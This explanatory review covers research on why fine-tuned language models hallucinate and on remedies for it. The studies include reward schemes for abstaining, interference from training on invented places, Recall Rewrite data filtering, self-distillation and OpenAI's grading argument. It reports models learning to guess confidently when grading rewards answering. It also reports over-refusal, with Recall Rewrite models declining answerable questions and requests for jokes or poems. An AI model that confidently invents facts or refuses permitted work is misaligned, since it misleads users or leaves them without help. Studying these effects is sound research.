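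If p is the probability of being right, the average score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. Under the first rule, answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. This rule is accuracy-only grading on a different scale, since adding 3 to every score and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Under the second rule, answering is better than abstaining only when p is above the confidence threshold of 0.6. A random guess among four letters would average −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining under the first rule but worse under the second.

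As expected from these sums, models trained with the first rule increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained. Kang and colleagues showed, about a year and a half before the OpenAI preprint, that training with a reward that gives no credit for abstaining can teach a model to guess.

Kang and colleagues then trained models to write longer answers, in the form of biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Checking every claim during RL would have been too slow, so a reward model predicted the score. The reward model can lack knowledge too. If it is trained on another model's writing, and claims it can't verify have high scores in that data, it may learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones.

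To test this, they trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5 and another on text from Llama 2 7B, the same base model that the reward models were built from. Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to score such claims low. Kang and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the average share of true claims in the finished models' answers:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
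|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on Llama text | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the Llama-based reward model produced at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so its higher share of true claims didn't come just from writing less. It was vaguer on unfamiliar subjects, though. Asked about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and an owner named Jimmy. The RL model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was still wrong about the short films. Kang and colleagues trained each model for a single task and left open whether the method would work for a general assistant.

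## City-like names and random identifiers: a 2026 test of why unknown facts do harm

Gekhman and colleagues did not determine whether SFT on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without knowledge or damages the facts it has stored. Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, tried to distinguish these two explanations in a study first released in April 2026.

They first repeated the 2024 experiment. They used SliCK to choose 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions of four kinds, such as which country a place is in, and fine-tuned a model on both sets together. They then tested it on HighlyKnown questions held out of training. Their main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

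In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. A model trained only on the known examples stayed at about 96%. Larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 11 to 12 points lower than the same models trained only on known examples.

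The model lost more of the facts it had known less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, however, barely changed after training on the mixture, from about 15% to about 14%, but fell to 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown examples alone. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protected the facts the model knew well but made the weakest ones harder to retrieve.

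### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the lost answers.

The behavioural explanation is their version of Schulman's argument that SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. If this is the main cause, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they are about, because they all give the model the same practice at answering without knowledge.

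According to the capacity explanation, a model has limited room for facts, and new ones push out old ones. If so, the harm should spread widely across the old facts and grow with the number of new ones.

The third explanation is interference. A model represents each place as a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar places tend to have similar vectors. Changing the model's parameters to store a fact about one place can therefore change its answers about similar places. If this explanation is right, learning facts about places that resemble nothing the model already knows should do little harm.

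### A million invented places

To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries at random. Every training question had the form "Which country is X located in?" In one condition, the places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1 million.

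The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, but facts about city-like names did far more harm to its old knowledge. A million of them lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 39 points, while facts about random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They used cosine similarity to compare the base model's internal vectors for each kind of name with those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table gives the average similarity in the model's last layer and the drop in accuracy after training on 10,000 facts.

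| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The form of the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels, a million facts about city-like names still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million facts about random identifiers still caused a drop of about 4.

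The model's internal representations of the held-out places also changed more after training on city-like names. In both conditions, their vectors moved by about 5% in the first epoch, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. The movement stopped there with random identifiers but continued to about 11% with city-like names. The vectors of the real places moved away from those of the invented ones.

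These results are strong evidence against the simple capacity explanation, since the model stored a million new facts about random identifiers and lost very little. They also count against the behavioural explanation as the main cause of the lost answers, because in both conditions the model practised naming countries for places it had never encountered, yet only the city-like names did much harm.

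The experiment is less clear about what kind of resemblance matters. Kaplan and colleagues call it semantic overlap, but "Bergadena" resembles real cities because it shares pieces of their names. Dang and colleagues tested wording and meaning separately by training a model on new facts in one reasoning task and measuring its accuracy on others. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. They varied the wording of whole tasks, whereas Kaplan and colleagues varied only the name, so the result may not apply to shared spelling in names.

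### A memory in which similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with a simplified model of memory. Each place x has a vector kₓ, called its key, and each country y has a vector u_y. A matrix W stores the facts by adding up the products of each country's vector and the keys of its places:

W = Σₓ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

To retrieve a fact, the memory gives each country the score s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ and returns the country with the highest score. One SFT step on a new place j with answer a changes the score of country y for an old place h by

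Δs_y(h) = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average country vector weighted by the model's current probabilities for place j, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The first product depends on the countries and the second on the overlap between the two places. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 point. If all keys have length 1 and Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7. If Italy had led Greece by 0.5 points for Milan and Italy's score didn't change, the model would now place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score would rise by only 0.1 and Italy would stay ahead.

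The effects of many new facts partly cancel out because the facts favour different countries. The remaining fluctuation grows with the square root of S, where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old place. An old fact is more likely to survive if its answer had a large lead before fine-tuning. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions, where the lead was presumably smaller.

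The derivation treats the keys as fixed, although they moved in the experiment. It also assumes that each new place has a different country and that none of these countries is the answer to a held-out question. Both of these assumptions were false in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much more.

Even that prediction fails in one case if the overlap is the similarity in the table. A million random identifiers would make S at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names could make it at most 10,000, because a squared overlap can't exceed 1. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the city-like names. The theory might still work if much of the 0.45 comes from features that are common to all the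 model's representations and play little part in retrieving facts. The overlap that matters for forgetting would then be much smaller for random identifiers.

Other experiments point to interference in stored facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining did no such damage. The researchers reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network that only matched random vectors to answers. The vectors were not designed to resemble one another, but the network had to store 8,192 of them, each only 64 numbers long. Crowding may therefore cause interference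 in a small enough memory, even when names are not similar.

The studies disagree about the role of attention, the part of a model that passes information between words. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning and concluded that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store many of a model's facts. Dang and colleagues found that new facts weaken attention to the person's name, and they reduced the harm by penalizing changes in the attention layers' output. A final round of training on known facts also repaired much of the damage. When these facts made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The repair extended to kinds of fact that the final round didn't include, so the model had probably kept many of the old facts but lost access to them. Kaplan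 and colleagues accept that interference may work this way.

### Two ways to limit the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies, one for developers who want a model to learn a task but no new facts, and one for those who want it to learn new facts too. The table shows the small Qwen model's results in the first experiment.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
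| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT, known examples only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones, though it still learned to answer in the required format. When the researchers trained only part of each feed-forward layer, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and scored 88.3% on the held-out questions, so the harm increased with the amount learned. In an appendix, they state that training all the attention parameters together is not enough to prevent forgetting, but their figures for this model show that it was enough.

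In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. The researchers trained the model on known examples for one epoch, froze a copy as the teacher, and then continued training on the full mixture with a second term in the loss:

loss = SFT loss + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next word and q(y) is the student's. The second term is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose the target is "Greece", to which the teacher gives almost no probability, while it gives Italy 40%. The sum is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the target's and the teacher's, which puts Greece at about 50% and Italy at 20%. The student would then answer "Greece" but keep some of the teacher's uncertainty. (Kaplan and colleagues also rescale the probabilities in the second term, which changes these figures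 somewhat.)

With this method, held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT. Methods that directly limited parameter changes did much worse, reaching at most 83.4% held-out accuracy. In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, the second term still worked when the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit.

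Kaplan and colleagues take the success of self-distillation as evidence for interference, because the method preserves the model's ranking of competing answers. But self-distillation penalizes changes to the model's outputs, which could also limit a new habit of guessing, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a related method to teach new skills and knowledge. The teacher is the student model with a demonstration in its prompt, and the student learns from text it writes itself. They report higher accuracy on the new tasks and much less forgetting than with SFT.

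To see whether their remedies worked on ordinary instruction data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They tested its memory with 229 questions about facts it could reliably recall before fine-tuning. They also used a larger model to compare the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses.

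| Model | Accuracy on known facts | Responses preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Under standard SFT, accuracy on known facts rose to 86.9% and then fell by 7.4 points, ending only about six of the 229 questions below the base model. The experiment gives some support to both remedies but only weak evidence that ordinary instruction tuning makes a model forget. The preference scores are also noisy, since the base model's score varied by 2 points between runs.

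### What remains of the imitation account

The results with random identifiers count against the claim that any unknown fact teaches a model to give ungrounded answers in general. They fit Goldberg's harmless case, in which a model just memorizes an unfamiliar answer. But unknown facts in real training data are usually about people, places and things with ordinary names, so the harm still matters in practice.

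Like most of the 2024 experiments, this one doesn't show what a model does when it lacks the answer, because the model had known the answer to every held-out question. After learning a million facts about random identifiers, a model could still place Milan in Italy but be more willing than before to name a country for a real town it knows nothing about. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure this. They also didn't train any model to abstain, so even the model trained only on known examples practised answering every question. The multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues did test unfamiliar questions, so it is still the better evidence on how SFT shapes a model's guesses.

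Random identifiers may also be a poor test of whether a habit spreads. They look like database entries, and a model might learn to supply countries for codes beginning with "Loc_" without changing how it treats ordinary place names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal signals that a model uses to distinguish names it recognizes from names it doesn't. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player, while strengthening the "known" signal could make it invent an answer. The experiment didn't involve random identifiers, but it shows that a model's willingness to answer can depend on how it classifies a name. The intermediate names can't rule out this explanation, because they look less like places as they contain more pieces of identifiers.

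Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on questions whose answers it couldn't know, and found that confident errors can arise before any fine-tuning. At first, the model learned only general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident in its predictions about 16,000 people who had never appeared in its training data. The best prediction for these people would have followed the general pattern, but the model favoured particular wrong answers.

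One possible reason is that when an unfamiliar name resembles familiar ones, the model retrieves some of their facts. Overlap between names could then cause both lost answers and confident errors about unfamiliar people. The model was still less confident about these people than about those it had learned about, so it had some information it could have used to abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured more directly how willing a model is to answer. Before the model wrote anything, they took its score for the most probable first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most probable first word of an abstention. A positive difference means the model is inclined to answer. In ten instruction-tuned models, the difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.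 Since they tested models only after post-training, their results don't show whether SFT caused this inclination to answer.

Taking the same measurement before and after SFT on invented places would fill the gap in the 2026 experiment. If training on facts about random identifiers made a model more willing to answer questions about real towns it doesn't know, but left its old knowledge intact, SFT would have taught it to guess while causing little interference. If only city-like names made the model more willing to answer, the cause could be either interference or a habit of guessing only about names that resemble places.

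## Removing unknown claims from instruction data: a 2026 comparison

Most of the earlier experiments trained models on answers of a few words. *Stick to What You Know*, released in August 2026 by researchers at AppTek and RWTH Aachen University, tests the imitation account on ordinary instruction data, which has much longer responses.

The researchers took 3,468 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, an open base model with 4 billion parameters, on the original responses and several rewritten versions. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a test that covers subjects such as computing, finance and geography.

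### How Recall Rewrite works

The researchers' main method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the base model can't recall. A second model, GPT-5 mini, does everything except answer the questions.

1. GPT-5 mini splits the target response into claims. It also lists knowledge that the response relies on without stating, such as the form of a haiku. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and deductions from the prompt, stay in automatically.
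2. For each remaining claim, it writes five quiz questions that shouldn't give away the answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. GPT-5 mini marks each answer as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that states it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
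5. GPT-5 mini deletes the unknown claims and changes as little else as possible. If too little is left, it replaces the whole response with a sentence declining to answer.

One response in the data contained the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. GPT-5 mini deleted the claim because all ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Another response identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model always named a U2 song instead, so the new target was an abstention.

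About 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge were unknown to Qwen 3 4B. Many claims needed no stored knowledge, so 87% of all claims remained after the unknown ones were removed. GPT-5 mini replaced 302 responses with abstentions.

Some of these decisions were wrong. The base model gave the correct year for Warsaw becoming the Polish capital in nine out of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and the claim was removed because three answers named the wrong one. GPT-5 mini also replaced seven responses with abstentions even though it had removed nothing from them. One of those responses was a simple deduction about whether a person who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza.

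Besides removing unknown claims from the data, Recall Rewrite therefore adds abstentions, much as Gekhman and colleagues did when they relabelled unknown trivia questions.

### Three other ways to choose the targets

The simplest alternative is to let the base model write its own targets. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea in *FLAME* after an experiment with Llama 2 7B. When they gave the base model retrieved documents to write biographies from, the share of supported claims rose from 39% to 55%. But a model fine-tuned on these biographies scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for one fine-tuned on biographies written without documents. This is what the imitation account predicts, since the documents contained facts the model didn't know. In the full FLAME method, the base model writes the targets for factual requests, while human responses remain the targets for requests such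 as stories.

*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes UNIT-cut, which keeps the human responses but removes the quarter of claims the model is most uncertain about. It estimates uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives to each claim's words. This takes less computation than collecting ten answers per claim, but the model's confidence only weakly indicates whether a claim is true. Even with the best possible cut-off, the uncertainty score separated true from false claims with a balanced accuracy of about 62%, where chance is 50%.

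Evidence Rewrite, which the 2026 researchers devised, adds fact-checking to FLAME. The base model writes a response and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes the training target using only the supported claims.

The table gives the biography results for Qwen 3 4B.

| Training | Abstentions (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported, as a share of claims | FActScore |
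|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Training with Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model declined to write half of those requested and made about half as many supported claims as it did with standard SFT. UNIT-cut improved reliability by 9 points and lost almost no supported claims.

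### Better answers or fewer answers

The last column makes Recall Rewrite look far better than it is. FActScore is the share of supported claims in each biography, averaged across people. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) left abstentions out of the average in *FActScore*, and warned that a model could still raise its score by abstaining often or writing less. The version in *Stick to What You Know* counts each abstention as a fully supported answer, so a model that declined every request would score 100.

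Recall Rewrite's 252 abstentions contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points. The other 26 points come from 248 biographies, which must therefore average about 52%. The same calculation gives about 34% for standard SFT. Leaving out the abstentions shrinks Recall Rewrite's gain over standard SFT from 42 points to about 19.

Even this comparison isn't like for like, because Recall Rewrite tended to abstain on people whom standard SFT described badly. Only standard SFT described 248 of the people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision.

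The researchers also counted true and false claims on the prompts that both models answered. We can use these counts to estimate how much of the improvement came from abstaining.

| Share of claims supported | Biographies | WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, all its answers | 36% | 77% |
| Standard SFT, prompts both models answered | 49% | 79% |
| Recall Rewrite, prompts both models answered | 56% | 84% |

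On biographies, abstaining accounts for about 12 points of the 20-point rise, and changes in the answers account for about 8. On WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite abstained only 55 times, changes in the answers account for about 5 points of the nearly 8-point rise.

The changed answers were mostly shorter. When both models wrote a biography, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, compared with 10.3 and 8.0 for Recall Rewrite. Recall Rewrite therefore made about 30% fewer true claims and 50% fewer false ones. Some of this difference could be a side effect of length, since Min and colleagues found that the later claims in a biography are less accurate. But Recall Rewrite also sometimes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Standard SFT described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while Recall Rewrite correctly described it as software for analysing single-cell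 data.

Across all 500 people, Recall Rewrite made about 7,000 fewer false claims and 2,500 fewer true ones. Abstentions account for nearly three quarters of the reduction in false claims. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the benefit of a true one.

The number of abstentions in the training data also made a large difference. When the researchers cut it from 302 to 100, Recall Rewrite abstained on only 66 people and the supported share fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut, which also produced far more supported claims. When they used a stricter test of what the model knew, the share rose to 49.8% with almost the same number of abstentions, so removing more claims helped.

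Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Llama 3.1 8B. Removing uncertain claims from the training responses made the model more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge, told to ignore accuracy, rated its answers as less helpful. They also tried keeping every claim and training the model to list the uncertain ones at the end of each answer. This preserved helpfulness, but the lists identified false claims little better than chance.

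### Changing only the share of known claims

The rewritten datasets differ in length, style and number of abstentions, so comparing them can't show that unknown claims cause hallucination. The researchers therefore ran a more controlled experiment on Qwen 3 4B. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. The sets differed only in which claims requiring stored knowledge the researchers kept. All of these claims were known in one set, half were in another, and none were in the third.

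| Known claims in training | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: supported share | WildHalu: supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

All three models trained on the same number of abstentions, but the model trained on known claims abstained on 214 people, while the other two abstained on 13 and 4. The unknown claims in the other two models' training answers almost cancelled the effect of the abstentions. Interference with stored facts could make biographies less accurate, but it wouldn't readily explain why a model would write about more people it doesn't know. The difference in abstentions is therefore evidence for the behavioural explanation that Kaplan and colleagues had found insufficient to account for lost answers.

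A likely reason is that the set with only known claims consistently trained the model to answer with facts it could recall and to abstain on prompts where it tended to recall less. The other two sets also trained it to answer with facts it couldn't recall, so what it could recall was a poor guide to when it should abstain. The random abstentions in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment had failed to teach selective abstention for much the same reason.

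The supported share hardly differs between 50% and 0% known claims, so the harm doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. The original Open Assistant responses, with about 79% known claims, fall in the untested range between 50% and 100%, so we can't tell from this experiment how much removing only some of the unknown claims would help.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The average number of claims in a training response fell from 16.5 in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown set, because most responses contained few unknown claims. The researchers also didn't compare the three models on the same people, so part of the 12-point gain in the share of supported claims again comes from avoiding difficult biographies.

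### A second model and unanswerable questions

Recall Rewrite had a similar but smaller effect on OLMo 3 7B. Compared with standard SFT, the share of biography claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, abstentions rose from 3 to 120, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

OLMo's developers publish the model after each stage of post-training, so Recall Rewrite could be compared with their own assistant. That assistant abstained on 9 people after SFT, 200 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 229 after RL. Over the same stages, the share of claims in its biographies that were supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%, which was higher than Recall Rewrite's share. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite reached 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the finished assistant. The two used different training data, and nobody tested whether later stages would preserve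 or add to the gains from Recall Rewrite.

The researchers used UnknownBench to test whether the Qwen models abstained at the right times. It has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones contain a false premise (FalseQA), an invented concept (NEC) or an invented noun substituted into an ordinary question (RefuNQ). Readers can calculate from the published scores how often each model declined each kind of question.

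| Test | Unanswerable questions declined: standard SFT → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined: standard SFT → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model declined many more questions, both answerable and unanswerable, but became only slightly better overall at telling the two apart. The share of questions it handled correctly, by answering the answerable ones and declining the others, fell by 2 points on FalseQA and rose by 4 on NEC and 3 on RefuNQ.

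The researchers emphasize the F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions declined. Recall Rewrite scores 69 to 70 on the three tests, the highest of the methods compared. But a model that declined every question would score 67, so these scores are weak evidence of good judgement.

The extra caution also affected requests that need no facts. On an instruction-following test, the model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. Some of the 302 abstentions in its training data were responses to such requests, including one for a funny joke. Its average score on four tests of general ability was close to that of standard SFT, at 68.9 compared with 69.8.

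### Why the base model's own answers didn't help

When Lin and colleagues first tested FLAME by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, it raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%, mainly by reducing false claims from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography. It produced no gain on Qwen 3 4B.

FLAME treats everything the base model writes as something it knows, but a base model also guesses. If it writes that a poet was born in town C, that may be only one of several towns it could have named. Training on that sentence teaches the model to state guesses as fact, just as training on a human response with an unfamiliar birthplace does, and the guess is more likely to be wrong than the human response. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters and probably guessed less often, which may explain why FLAME helped it. The two studies also prepared their data differently, so model size may not be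 the only reason.

The method also puts little pressure on the model to stop guessing. SFT pushes a model to give each answer as often as it appears in the targets, and a model trained on its own samples already roughly matches those frequencies.

Fact-checking the base model's responses raised the supported share from FLAME's 34.0% to 37.8%, and also lengthening them raised it to 42.3%. False claims in the targets therefore seem to be part of the problem. But in Evidence Rewrite, GPT-4o mini also rewrote the responses, so the improvement may not come from fact-checking alone.

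### Changing the loss instead of the data

A developer can also leave the responses alone and change how strongly the model learns from them. In PRISM, by Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, an automatic procedure marks the words in each target that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score, which is higher when its facts have weaker support. Training then minimizes

loss = SFT loss + λ × average of αₜ × [−log(1 − pₜ)]

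Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives to target word t. The weight αₜ increases with the risk and is zero for words that state no fact. For a risky word, the added term grows with pₜ, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 2.30 at 0.9. It applies only where the target word is already the model's most probable word and would remain so after the intended reduction in its probability. The model can still learn the word, but the term penalizes probabilities close to 1.

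With λ at 0.1, the average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three tests supply reference documents, so they measure how well a model uses a text more than how it behaves when it must rely on memory. The risk scores also reflect how well a claim is supported, which can differ from whether the model being trained knows it. Xu and colleagues therefore provide only indirect evidence on the imitation account.

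## Accuracy-only grading: OpenAI's argument of 2025 and 2026

In the biography test, the model trained with Recall Rewrite made about half as many true claims as the model trained with standard SFT, and less than a quarter as many false ones. A score that counted only true claims would have ranked the Recall Rewrite model far behind. According to the grading account, developers judge most models by such scores. Kalai and colleagues first prove a theorem about why pretraining produces false statements, then give a much simpler argument about why post-training fails to remove them.

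### Generating statements and judging them

The theorem connects generating text to a task called Is-It-Valid, in which the model classifies statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random.

A language model can do this task through its probabilities. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem says that

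generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, and δ measures miscalibration.

A numerical example shows why this holds. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors. It gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them more than 10% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of the training text consists of valid statements that the model rejects. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output will also fall below the threshold. Valid statements in that 30% can make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 30% must be errors. The model's total rate of generating errors is therefore at least 40% minus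 |V|/|E|. Its classification error rate is 20%, the average of 10% and 30%, which explains the factor of 2.

Birthdays show how tight the result can be. Suppose a model knows nothing about some people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model rejects every date because 1/365 is below that threshold. It misclassifies only the correct dates, which gives a classification error rate of one half. By the theorem, at least 99.7% of the birthdays it states will be wrong. The actual figure is 364 out of 365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

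### The calibration condition

The theorem would be false without δ, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. δ is the gap between how often statements from the training text fall above the threshold and how often the model's own statements do. All of the abstaining model's statements fall above the threshold, but few from the training text do, because the training text seldom contains "I don't know". Its δ is therefore close to 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about its errors.

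Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number close to 1, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to δ. When δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction would therefore lower the loss, and training can continue to reduce it. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would satisfy it.

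The theorem therefore applies to models that have learned to match their training text, and developers can change a model afterwards. In a talk about the preprint, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. It can also change calibration. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less so afterwards.

The proof does not depend on anything specific to pretraining, however. In the version of the theorem that includes prompts, Kalai and colleagues mention distillation as a case where the training data consists of valid dialogues. The theorem also covers a model that minimizes the SFT loss on true answers, provided that later questions resemble those in training. The mathematics behind the first half of the grading account therefore also supports the imitation account.

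### Facts that appear only once

The theorem's best-known consequence concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already linked the hallucination rate for such facts to the share that occur exactly once in the training data. The 2025 preprint extends the result to questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know".

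The link comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birds in a naturalist's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of further such statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model will still name dates for these people, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong, so at least about 20% of its birthday statements should be errors.

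The share of facts that appeared once in the training text indicates only how many facts the text left out. The model isn't necessarily wrong about the facts that appeared once. It may well have memorized a birthday from a single obituary.

The full statement is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. The bound holds with probability at least 99%. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% for a billion training statements but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher rate.

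In their introduction, they describe s as the share of facts that appear once, but in the theorem it is the share of statements that give such facts. Suppose the training text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 other people's ten times each. Then 20% of the facts appear once, but they account for only 20 of the 820 statements, so s is 2.4%. The theorem's error rate also gives more weight to people who come up often, so a test with one question per person could show a much higher error rate.

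Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a model that fits the task poorly. They also mention that models repeat falsehoods from their training text, though post-training tends to reduce these errors.

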